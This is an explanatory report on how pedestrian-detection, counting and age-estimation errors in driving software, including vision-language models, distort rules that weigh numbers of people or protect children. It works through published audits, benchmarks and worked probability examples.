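| Detector | Light-skinned missed, first version | Dark-skinned missed, first version | Light-skinned missed, later version | Dark-skinned missed, later version |
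|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |

Nearly all of the original disparity came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. They missed a third of dark-skinned pedestrians in the first version and fewer than 4% in the later one. Without these two detectors, the first version's average dry-weather gap falls from 7.4 points to 1.2. The other six detectors' miss rates for dark-skinned people changed by less than half a point between versions.

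Because the results for those six detectors stayed the same, the pedestrians and their labels almost certainly did not change. The most likely explanation is an error in how the team ran or scored YOLOX and RetinaNet the first time. Both also missed many more people overall in the first version. YOLOX, for example, missed 28.30% of adults in dry weather, compared with 10.45% in the later version. The miss rates alone are not enough to identify the error.

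The later results therefore no longer support some of the first version's advice. Li and colleagues had warned that one-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass, discriminated particularly against dark-skinned pedestrians. The two general detectors of this type were YOLOX and RetinaNet. The press release attributed the skin-tone gap to uneven training data, but that gap has since almost disappeared. The age gap remained, at 21.95 points in the first version's dry-weather table and 21.28 in the later version's.

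The revision doesn't prove that detectors detect people of all skin tones equally well. In the later version's overall results, CSP still misses dark-skinned people 3.39 points more often, while RetinaNet misses light-skinned people 3.90 points more often, and opposite differences like these cancel out in an average. The skin-tone labels appear to be those of Wilson and colleagues, since the counts match exactly (2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people). If so, they cover only large, clearly visible figures, and the result provides little evidence about people farther away.

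Skin tone may matter more when software looks for faces. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 photographs by perceived ethnicity and trained a face detector on them. About 71% of the photographs showed White people. The detector performed notably worse on Black people's faces, and leaving Black people out of the training images increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. Online age checks must find a face before estimating an age, so this disparity could affect who gets through them.

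### Body size and other explanations

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to body size. A small figure gives a detector fewer pixels to work with. When the team plotted the boxes around all the pedestrians, those around children and those around people the detectors missed both tended to be small. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because children differ from adults in other ways.

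Children made up only 3% of the people Li and colleagues labelled by age, and Brandão suggested that successful detectors may have adapted too closely to datasets full of adults. More pictures of children may not be enough to fix this. In one small experiment, adding mirrored copies of the training images of children mostly improved the detector's detection of adults, while giving the same detector larger images improved its detection of children. This is some evidence that the problem is children's small size in the images rather than their scarcity in the data, although a mirrored photograph adds much less variety than a new one.

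The scoring rule may also exaggerate the effect of size. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right dimensions but places it six pixels too far right and six too low. The overlap is 45% for a person 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, which counts as a miss, but 67% for a person 40 wide and 100 tall, which counts as a success. A car could well brake for either box, so some of the "missed" children may be children whom the software detected but located badly.

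To separate size from age, a test would have to compare children and adults who look equally tall in the image. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. The test should also match the lighting and how much of each person is visible. If the detectors then missed both groups equally often, size would be the cause. If a gap remained, researchers would have to look at training data, posture, clothing or body proportions.

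Such a test needs many more children than anyone has labelled so far. If detectors miss about 30% of people within one band of heights, researchers would need about 650 children in that band alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference at the 5% significance level, even with unlimited adults. The four datasets together contain 591 children in total.

Knowing why a detector misses children would help engineers choose a remedy, such as sharper cameras or more varied training images. But a child missed because of their size is in as much danger as one missed for any other reason. If a child and an adult are both 20 metres ahead, the car has to detect both at that distance, even if its software would also miss the adult at 30 metres.

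### Pose, occlusion and the score threshold

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tried a simpler control for size, but studied posture rather than age. It used 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, almost ten times as many as Li's study. The dataset already recorded the position of 17 points on each body, such as knees, elbows and ears, and whether something hid them. Software could use these points to label posture automatically, which made the larger sample possible.

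The team ran eight detectors, including recent YOLOv12 models, and kept every detection with a confidence score of at least 0.25. On average, the detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or spread legs, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with bent ones. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from the back and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. These misses matter because someone standing still with legs together may be waiting to cross, and someone seen from the side is often already crossing.

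Occlusion, where something blocks the view of part of the body, had a larger effect. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for an upper-body joint and 4.7 for a point on the head.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the sample. Every effect kept its direction, and the average gaps for posture and viewing angle changed by at most 1.4 points, so size does not explain why side views are hard to detect. The same control would be weaker for age, because the children left in the sample would still be smaller than the adults and would mostly be standing close to the car.

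The detectors did better when people's knees were bent, as a running child's are, though the study did not look at crouching separately. This partly counts against Brandão's suggestion that children might be harder to detect because they run, play and bend down. Occlusion is more worrying for children, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide a child up to the shoulders. Li and colleagues included only people who were almost fully visible, so their 44% excludes children stepping out between parked cars.

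Raising the threshold increased the miss rate far more for some detectors than for others. The table gives the share of pedestrians each detector missed when the team kept every detection and when it kept only those scoring at least 0.75.

| Detector | Missed, all detections kept | Missed, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.20% | 10.80% |
| F2DNet | 3.57% | 39.50% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.52% | 51.31% |
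| ALFNet | 7.17% | 60.62% |
| CSP | 12.61% | 52.23% |

YOLOv12-X had drawn a box around almost 95% of the pedestrians, but it gave many of those boxes low scores, and the higher threshold discarded them. The disparities grew along with the misses. For the same detector, the gap between people with legs together and people with legs apart widened from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Such disparities depend partly on the threshold, so an engineer could shrink them by lowering it and accepting more false alarms. If detectors also tend to give children low scores, lowering the threshold could shrink the age gap too, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues had no age labels to check this.

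Extra training on pedestrians narrowed the gaps for legs, elbows and hidden joints in a smaller YOLOv12 model. But at the 0.25 threshold, it widened the gap between side and back views from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

### From research detectors to cars on the road

All of these studies tested research software on single photographs. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argues in the King's College London press release that commercial systems very probably have the same problem. Zhang says that manufacturers don't disclose their pedestrian detection software but usually build it on the same open-source systems. The suspicion is reasonable, but a manufacturer's miss rates could still differ if it retrains the network on its own images, sets a different threshold or adds other sensors.

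A manufacturer could reply that a car doesn't rely on one photograph. It may carry lidar and radar, and its cameras capture the same pedestrian repeatedly as it approaches. Brandão gave lidar and repeated views as reasons to expect a different disparity in real driving.

Lidar detectors miss fewer pedestrians than camera detectors. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, compared three of each on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The camera detectors missed 43 to 48% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors 15 to 37%. Distance and apparent size also affected the lidar detectors less, which should help children if size is their main disadvantage. But the lidar detectors detected people who were standing, sitting or lying down less reliably than people who were moving, so lidar introduces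 a disparity of its own.

The benefit of repeated views depends on whether the errors are independent. At the average miss rates of Li and colleagues, software that got five independent looks at each pedestrian would miss a child all five times with probability 0.4389⁵, or about 1.6%, and an adult with probability 0.2375⁵, or about 0.08%. Both risks are far lower than with a single look, but the child's is now over 20 times the adult's instead of 1.8 times. Successive images are much alike, however. A small figure in the shade of a van will still be small and shaded a tenth of a second later, so the software may well miss it again for the same reason. The true benefit therefore lies somewhere between zero and the benefit calculated here.

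A test that measures only whether a detector eventually finds each pedestrian would not show differences in how quickly it finds them. If it finds an adult at once and a child a second later, a car travelling at 50 km/h has about 14 metres less in which to stop for the child.

Track tests can capture all of this at once, because they test the whole car and measure whether it stops. To reveal a disparity, a test would have to send the same car at the same speed towards child-sized and adult-sized dummies, by day and by night, and repeat each run enough times to compare how often the car stops. Varying the dummies' clothing, including reflective strips, would show whether the things that make people easier for human drivers to see also make them easier for the software to detect.

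Reports of incidents on the street are harder to interpret. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a two-year-old girl who fell in a San Francisco crosswalk in August 2026. Her father says a Waymo robotaxi stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. We can't tell from that distance when the software detected the girl, or whether it would have detected an adult sooner.

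A second set of reports concerns children whom a car may have no chance to see. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for fully deploying the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Drivers must stop for the bus whether or not they can see a child, so these cases are not evidence that the cars overlook children. The rule protects even a child whom no detector could find, provided that the car recognises the bus and its signals and obeys them.

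Incidents alone cannot show whether deployed cars miss children more often than adults, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of each the cars passed safely. A fair comparison would need those totals and the distance at which the software first detected each person. The researchers quoted by King's College London asked manufacturers to be more open about how their detectors perform, and these figures would be the most useful to publish.

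## How wrong counts distort rules that weigh numbers

Software that follows the rule "harm the fewest people" can count only the people it detects. If it misses children more often than adults, children carry less weight in the count, even though the rule counts each person once, regardless of age. With the average miss rates from the audit by Li and colleagues, a child counts as about 0.74 of an adult.

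Suppose *n* members of a group stand on one side of the road, and the detector misses each of them with probability *m*. On average, the group adds *n* × (1 − *m*) to the count for that side. The average miss rates were 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults, so a child adds 0.5611 on average and an adult adds 0.7625. A child therefore adds about 0.74 times as much to the count as an adult.

The implied weight varies with the detector, from 0.65 for RetinaNet to 0.81 for MGAN. It also fell from 0.72 by day to 0.59 at night, even though the ratio between the two groups' miss rates was smaller at night, because a counting rule depends on the share of people found, not the share missed. The night figure is based on few children.

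A weight below 1 can reverse a comparison between two groups. Four children add 2.24 to the count on average and three adults add 2.29, so the three adults count as the slightly larger group. No designer chose this effect, and nobody would notice it from reading the rule.

### Three children against two adults

An average doesn't show how much the count varies from one image to the next. Suppose a car can't stop and must steer towards either three children or two adults. Under the rule "harm the fewest people", it should steer towards the adults. To find how often the software would get this right, assume that it uses a single image, misses each person independently, and never detects a person who isn't there.

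At the average miss rates, the chances of detecting zero, one, two or all three of the children are 8.5%, 32.4%, 41.5% and 17.7%. The chances of detecting zero, one or both adults are 5.6%, 36.2% and 58.1%. Multiplying the chances for each combination and adding the products gives the first row of the table. The other rows change one or more of the assumptions.

| Case | Sees more on the side with three | Tie | Sees more on the side with two |
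|---|---|---|---|
| Three children, two adults, average miss rates | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| The same, with Faster R-CNN's miss rates | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Three adults, two adults, average miss rates | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Any three people against any two, everyone missed 15% of the time | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Three children, two adults, each group seen or missed as a whole | 56% | 10% | 33% |
| Three children, two adults, five independent images | 95% | 5% | under 1% |

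In the first case, the software identifies the larger group little more than a third of the time. The rule also doesn't cover ties. If the software settled them by coin toss, it would steer towards the three children 45% of the time, or 35% with Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors that missed the fewest people.

Some of this error would remain even if the software detected children and adults equally well. When the larger group consists of three adults, the software still gets the comparison right only 62% of the time. The fall from 62% to 37% comes from missing children more often. The fourth row applies the lowest miss rate that Kuznietsov and colleagues found for lidar, 15%, to both children and adults. Even at that rate, the sensor would fail to identify the larger group in 29% of cases.

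The independence assumption is doubtful, because people who stand together are often hidden by the same object. A van might hide all three children at once. The fifth row shows the extreme case, in which the software detects either the whole group or nobody in it. Reversals rise from 27% to 33%, but ties become much rarer, so if a coin toss settles ties, the car would head towards the children 39% of the time instead of 45%. The implied weight of a child is still 0.74, because correlated misses change how often the count is wrong but not its average.

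Tracking could help much more. A tracker follows people from one image to the next and can keep counting someone whom the detector found only once. If the detector's misses were independent across five images, the software would rank the groups correctly 95% of the time. But the detector tends to miss the same people in successive images, and if it missed exactly the same people every time, the figure would stay at 37%.

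If the software combines images by averaging the number of people in each, more images increase its confidence in the implied weights. With four children and three adults, it would settle on the wrong answer. It needs to keep a running list of everyone seen so far, with each person entered only once.

False alarms would distort the comparison further. Each report of a person who isn't there adds 1 to the count, while a real child adds 0.56 on average. Lowering the detection threshold would bring the children's weight closer to the adults', but it would also cause more false alarms.

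### Dividing the count by recall

Ecologists have long dealt with a similar problem, because wildlife surveys rarely detect every animal. Rushing Lab's lecture *How many are there?* gives a standard correction, which divides the count by the probability of detecting an animal that is present and, if the survey covered only part of the area, by the share covered. For a street scene, the detection probability is the detector's recall, so two detected children become 2 / 0.5611, or 3.56, and two detected adults become 2 / 0.7625, or 2.62. If the recall figures are right, the corrected counts equal the true numbers on average.

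This correction would raise the chance of ranking the three children above the two adults from 37% to 73%. Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties correctly. The 27% of cases in which the software detected more adults than children stay wrong, because one detected child is corrected to only 1.78, while two detected adults are corrected to 2.62. If the detector misses all three children, as it does in about one image in twelve, their corrected count is still zero, because the correction divides the detected count by recall.

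With two children on one side and two adults on the other, raw counts make the adults look more numerous 47% of the time and the children 16%. Corrected counts still favour the adults 47% of the time, but favour the children 52% of the time. The correction therefore brings the two groups close to even rather than simply favouring children.

However, the gain depends on knowing who is a child. If the software divides both counts by the same overall recall, the larger count stays larger, so the correction can't change the verdict. It needs a separate recall for each group, so it must estimate the age of everyone it detects. A child it mistakes for an adult adds only 1.31 to the corrected count instead of 1.78. The people it misses have no age label, and the output doesn't show whether a child or an adult is more likely to be missing from a particular side. Even an attribute-blind rule, which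 ignores age when it decides, would need age estimates to count fairly in this way.

A single recall for each group is also too crude to correct the count in one scene. The 56% for children is an average over many photographs of clearly visible children, and the chance of detecting a child behind a van may be close to zero. If the software somehow had the correct figure for that chance, say 10%, it would turn one detection into an estimate of ten children. The US Geological Survey's page for *Estimating the number of animals in wildlife populations* (2005) cautions against using raw counts as an index unless the detection probability is known to be constant for the comparison. A driving system comparing two sides of a street usually cannot check whether that probability is the same on both.

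Small numbers also make counting errors harder to correct. White (2005), in *Correcting wildlife counts using detection probabilities*, notes that surveys often contain too few animals for the usual methods of estimating detectability. A wildlife team can repeat the survey or combine it with others, but a car approaching five people has only a second or two to respond.

Another approach avoids age labels by comparing two independent counts of the same people. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar panel registers, summarises this method, called dual-system estimation. Its simplest form multiplies the two counts and divides by the number of people who appear in both. If a camera finds four people, lidar finds three, and two people appear in both, the estimate is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Together the sensors found five different people, so they probably missed one.

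This works only if people the camera misses are no harder for the lidar to find than anyone else. A van blocks both sensors, and a small child may be hard for both to detect, so the estimate will tend to be too low in the cases that matter most. The estimate is also unstable with so few people. If only one person appeared in both sets, it would jump to 12.

Correction is better suited to totals over many images. In *DISCount* (2023), people check a sample of images by eye and use the results to correct a detector's counts for the whole collection. The solar audit similarly measures a detector's errors on a checked sample and gives the corrected total as a range instead of a single number. Without such a correction, the total can be badly wrong. In *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a study of automated chimpanzee surveys, almost a thousand missed observations helped make the population estimate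 too low. A city could use corrected totals to learn how many children cross at a junction each month, but a car couldn't use them to determine how many are there now.

### How accurately current software counts

Some software estimates the size of a whole crowd instead of detecting people one by one, which might matter when a failing drone has to choose where to come down. *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best specialised counters are off by about 48 people per image on ShanghaiTech A, a standard set of crowd photographs. Those images contain an average of 501 people, according to *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026), so the error is roughly 10%. Counters this accurate can tell a crowd of 500 from one of 200, but they can't reliably tell it from one of 520.

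Counting the different people who pass through a video is harder, because the software must recognise someone it has already counted. *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors* (2026) reports errors of 31 to 34% for three trackers on videos of dense crowds. In one scene with 734 people, a tracker called ByteTrack counted 1,467 and another, HeadHunter-T, counted 219. In a scene of similar size, ByteTrack came within 24 of the correct number. A street with five people is far easier, but these results are a reason not to assume that tracking will correct the errors of single images, since it can replace missed people with people counted twice.

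Some developers want to use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to make driving decisions. These models can also count. Farazi and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters to count crowds, and it was off by an average of 82 people across four collections. Giving it a specialised counter's estimate, printed as digits in a second image, reduced the error to 63. The model relied heavily on this estimate. When the team substituted false estimates, the average error differed by as much as 877 people between conditions.

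Larger general-purpose models count small groups well and large ones poorly. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on videos of 5 to 50 identical cubes or spheres. GPT-5.4 gave the exact number for 95% of the videos with 5 objects but 7% of those with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 93% of the videos with 5 objects and for fewer than 20% at every tested count of 18 or more. People shown the same frames for a subset of the videos were right 91% of the time. Most of GPT-5.4's mistakes were small, and 70.5% of its answers were within 10% of the true number.

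A small counting error matters little when one group is much larger, but it can change the result of the comparison when the groups are close in size. Some models also gave certain numbers unusually often. LLaVA-Video-7B answered "20" for 716 of the 2,600 videos and never answered "40". It would probably report groups of 19 and 21 as equal, even if the count were repeated many times.

Errors can also be infrequent but large. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 4.4 objects, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7 and GPT-5.4 by 8.6. Scores that give large errors more weight were much worse, which suggests occasional serious mistakes in crowded images. *UNICBench* (2026) also found enough extreme errors to raise the average well above the typical error. The direction of the errors depends on the model. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) found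 that InternVL3-78B undercounted more often than it overcounted, while GPT-5 showed no obvious bias. Large random errors would often reverse a comparison between two groups even if the model were unbiased, but undercounting both groups by the same proportion wouldn't.

Comparing groups adds a step to counting them. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports that models have particular difficulty when an image contains several types of object. In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) tested models on everyday images. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered 78% of simple counting questions correctly but only 29% of questions about how many more there were of one thing than another. The newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 91% and 76% on the same two tasks. The models would do better than these comparison scores suggest at applying "harm the fewest people", because that rule requires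 knowing only which group is larger, not the exact difference.

Progress has been uneven. Qwen3.5 models scored 11 to 15 percentage points higher overall when allowed to reason step by step before answering. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models at counting dense groups, did worst when the object was absent, correctly answering zero only 55% of the time, compared with 96% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. A model that is good at finding people in a crowd may therefore also be prone to reporting people who aren't there.

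Nearly all of this evidence concerns objects in general, and none of it compares how well vision-language models count children versus adults. Li's audit makes it possible to calculate a child's implied weight for detectors, but nobody can do the same for these models without separate figures for the two groups.

### When the choice stops responding to the numbers

A model might count correctly without the count affecting its choice. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether numbers affect a model's moral choices when it is given a picture. They built the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a program that draws dilemmas in the style of a simple video game and prints a description of each one in the image.

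One experiment used nine dilemmas in which acting would sacrifice some people to save others. The ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ran from 1:10 to 10:1, while the characters' other features stayed neutral. Six models answered only yes or no, under three conditions. In text mode, the model received a written description. In caption mode, it first described the image and copied the printed text, then answered from what it had written. In image mode, it answered directly from the picture.

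In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when one person would be saved for every ten sacrificed, and about 60% when the ratio was reversed. In image mode, it acted 30 to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted in about 10% of cases in text mode and nearly always in image mode, however many people would be sacrificed. Most models responded to the numbers in caption mode much as they did in text mode.

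LLaMA's choices in image mode hardly depended on the numbers, so a rule that weighs numbers has no effect on a model that behaves this way. This failure differs from the one in the three-against-two example, where the software followed the rule but received the wrong counts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that visual input disrupts the models' moral reasoning. To rule out faulty perception, they asked each model to copy the text in the images and compared the result with the original. For the experiment on numbers, the similarity was at least 95% for every model and 99% for LLaMA. The models could therefore probably read the descriptions, but this test doesn't fully exclude misperception.

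The score measures matching text characters, and the numbers take up few of them. A model that copied a 400-character description with only one wrong digit would still score above 99%. Copying text on request also doesn't show that a model uses the text when asked for an immediate yes or no. It may rely mainly on the drawn figures, which the check did not cover. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions about the number and traits of the characters, but they used the answers to measure how often it refused to respond, not how often it was right.

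Qwen3-VL-8B's response to the numbers also weakened in image mode. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that the model answers 88% of everyday counting questions correctly, which suggests it could count many of the smaller groups. But it scored 29% on differences between groups in HoloCount, which suggests it might struggle to compare them.

Even so, ordinary miscounting is a poor explanation for why LLaMA acted equally often at 1:10 and 10:1. A model that counted ten people as eight would still have the larger number on the correct side. LLaMA must either have failed to extract the numbers at all or have extracted them and not used them. In caption mode, where the models wrote everything down first, they could usually extract and use the numbers.

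Caption mode may have helped for a reason unrelated to vision, however, because it let the model work through the scene in words, while image mode required an immediate answer. Two further conditions would help separate these explanations. In one, the model would reason in writing before answering from the image. In the other, it would see the printed description on a blank background. If the response stayed flat without the drawing, distraction by the drawing couldn't be the cause.

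A further experiment used 10,240 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one group unless the model diverts it towards another. The versions varied the number of people in each group and their race, gender and profession. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the numbers accounted for about 22% of the influence on its choices in caption mode and less than 5% in image mode, while the share for the characters' traits rose from 58% in caption mode to 95% in image mode. Because these are shares of a total, the traits' share could have risen only because the numbers lost influence. In another part of the study, where only one trait varied at a time, preferences between groups nearly vanished in image mode. Together, the results are stronger evidence that numbers lose influence in image mode than that bias grows.

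The text-reading check is weaker for this experiment. LLaMA's similarity score fell to 84% and GPT-4o-mini's to 67%, partly because the models sometimes refused to copy the text. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 99.6%.

These results may not hold for current systems, because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and developers have since released several newer generations. Two results give some reason to expect improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the numbers almost as strongly with images as with text, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. A developer would still have to test a newer model with images before trusting it with a rule that weighs numbers, since good answers to written dilemmas did not predict good answers to pictures for most of the models tested.

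### Errors of seeing and errors of judging

A wrong moral verdict can come from an error in perceiving the scene or an error in judging it, and the two need different remedies. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference inside models small enough to run in a car in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They made sets of simulated street scenes that were identical except for one feature, such as the number of pedestrians ahead, which ranged from zero to four. They trained a simple classifier to predict that feature from the model's internal activity.

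The team found two kinds of mistake. In a perceptual failure, the classifier can't find the information. In a cognitive failure, the information is there but the model still answers wrongly. The information also faded quickly as the pedestrians or objects moved farther away, which is a serious weakness for a car that needs to count people while it still has room to stop. Applying the same method to LLaMA's flat response could show whether the ratio of lives was present inside the model when it answered.

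*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates errors of visual understanding from errors of moral reasoning without looking inside the model. The benchmark has 1,160 everyday scenarios and now includes results for models up to GPT-5. Each scenario is an image with a line of dialogue in a speech bubble, and the model has to say, for example, whether the behaviour is wrong. The team then replaces the image with a written description and asks again. They count an error as visual if the model is wrong with the image but right with the text, and as one of moral reasoning if it is wrong both times.

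Models with similar scores failed for different reasons. DeepSeek-VL2-40B made mostly visual errors, while Yi-VL-6B had more trouble with moral reasoning. Larger and newer models made fewer visual errors but almost as many reasoning errors. If the same holds for dilemmas about numbers, better vision will improve a model's counts but not the weight it gives them.

The classification can count chance results as visual errors, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right with the text and wrong with the image. DeepSeek-VL2-40B scored 0.520 with images and 0.522 with text. These scores are so close that the images must have helped about as often as they hurt, so some of the model's apparent visual errors may be inconsistency. The evidence of visual errors is clearer for mPLUG-Owl2-8B, which scored 0.681 with text and only 0.476 with images. GPT-5 did slightly better with images than with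 text (0.771 against 0.728), so images don't always make moral judgement worse.

MM-MoralBench doesn't vary the number of people, but its method would also work for testing a rule that weighs numbers. A tester could show a model photographs with a known number of people on each side, ask for both counts, and separately ask which way to steer. The tester would then describe the same scenes in words, first with the true numbers and then with the model's own counts. If the model chooses correctly from the true numbers, but its choice from the photograph follows its own mistaken counts, it needs better perception. If its choice from the photograph contradicts its own counts, more accurate counting won't fix the problem.

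## How age errors distort rules that protect the young

A system that gives children extra protection has to identify who is a child. Even if it detects everyone, it can label a child as an adult or an adult as a child, and both mistakes shrink the advantage the rule is meant to give children. If the system labels 80% of children and 10% of adults as children, a rule meant to count every child twice will, on average, count a child only 1.64 times as heavily as an adult.

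### How errors dilute a weight

Suppose a rule gives an adult a weight of 1 and a child a weight of *w*, and the software applies *w* to everyone it labels a child. Let *s* be the share of children it labels as children (its recall) and *f* the share of adults it labels as children by mistake. A child receives the weight *w* with probability *s* and a weight of 1 otherwise. An adult receives *w* with probability *f*. The average weights are therefore

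child: *s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × 1 = 1 + (*w* − 1) × *s*

adult: *f* × *w* + (1 − *f*) × 1 = 1 + (*w* − 1) × *f*

With *w* = 2, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a child's effective weight is 1.8 and an adult's is 1.1, which gives the ratio of 1.64. That calculation assumes the detector detects everyone. With the average miss rates in the audit by Li and colleagues, the ratio would fall to about 1.20.

A designer who knows *s* and *f* can compensate by raising *w*. A weight of 2.67 would raise the ratio from 1.64 back to 2. But the ratio can never reach *s*/*f*, which is 8 in this example. A weight of 10 gives a ratio of 4.3, and a weight of 100 gives 7.4. So a designer who thinks harm to a child is ten times as bad as the same harm to an adult can't make the software act on that view, even on average, without better labels.

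Raising the weight also doesn't help a child whom the software mistakes for an adult. If a rule compares one child with one adult and protects whoever has the greater weight, it favours the child only when the software labels both correctly, which happens 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In 26% of cases both people get the same label and the rule doesn't settle the choice. In the other 2% the software swaps the labels and the rule favours the adult. These percentages are the same whether *w* is 2 or 2,000.

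### When few of the people are children

Children made up 2.9% of the people Li's team labelled by age in street photographs. Suppose software correctly labels 90% of children but mislabels 5% of adults as children. Out of 1,000 people, it would correctly label about 26 of the 29 children and mislabel about 49 of the 971 adults. Only about 35% of the 75 people labelled as children would be children.

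Outside a school where half the people are children, 95% of the people the same software labels as children would actually be children. The weight would be diluted by the same amount as before, because the formula compares an average child with an average adult, however many there are of each. A designer therefore also needs to know how common children are where the system will operate, which a test that reports only *s* and *f* leaves out.

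Whether a precision of 35% is tolerable depends on the rule. A system like the prototype of Pu and colleagues, which brakes with a wider safety margin for children, would give the 49 adults more room than the rule requires and cause some delay. Under "spare the younger person", a false label could put one adult at risk to protect another adult who merely looks young. *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3% for nine in ten "child" labels on this street to be right.

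### How accurately software estimates age from a face

The most extensive measurements of age estimation use photographs of faces, usually taken at close range with the person facing the camera. They probably understate the errors a system would make when judging a pedestrian's age from a moving car. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of commercial and academic software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

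For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. That average ignores the direction of the error, which matters a great deal when the purpose is to keep minors out. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also tested a policy called Challenge 25, which lets in anyone whose estimated age is at least 25 and asks everyone else for other proof. NIST calls a minor who gets through a "false positive", but the same mistake would be a false negative if the system were used to identify children.

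The table gives results for seven of the algorithms on the immigration office photographs. The last five columns show the share of 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or older. The column for all 17-year-olds averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Algorithm | Average error, ages 18–24 | All 17-year-olds | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Europe |
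|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula-000 | 2.2 years | 2.4% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Innovatrics-001 | 2.3 years | 4.8% | 17% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Cognitec-000 | 2.5 years | 2.7% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Idemia-002 | 2.6 years | 1.9% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Yoti-003 | 3.3 years | 6.7% | 11% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog-001 | 3.3 years | 13.4% | 13% | 31% | 10% | 4% |
| Neurotechnology-000 | 3.7 years | 35.3% | 39% | 12% | 76% | 6% |

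Idemia-002 let through the fewest 17-year-olds of all 33 algorithms, and the worst algorithm let through 52%. An algorithm's average error is a poor predictor of how many 17-year-olds it lets through. Innovatrics-001 had a smaller average error than Idemia-002 but let through two and a half times as many.

Most algorithms passed girls more often than boys, though Neurotechnology-000 passed 76% of East African boys and 39% of East African girls. No region always had the highest rate. East European boys usually had the lowest, but Dermalog-001 passed almost a third of East European girls. NIST's photographs aren't labeled by ethnicity, so it uses region of birth as a stand-in. The margins of error for individual groups run to several percentage points, so chance could explain the small differences in the table, but not the largest ones.

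Newer algorithms have narrowed some of these gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that an algorithm submitted in early 2026 had an average error of 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, the lowest of any entry. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 was 1.7%, and that differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest entries. The 1.7% isn't broken down by age, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.9% for 17-year-olds.

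### Age buffers

Challenge 25 relies on a buffer, a gap between the legal age and the estimated age that the software requires. Suppose the software's errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. The average absolute error is then about 2.4 years, close to that of the better algorithms in the NIST test.

With the cut-off at 18, a person aged exactly 17 gets through if the software overestimates their age by a year or more. One year is a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of errors are overestimates of at least that size. With the cut-off at 25, the software has to overestimate by eight years or more, which happens 0.4% of the time.

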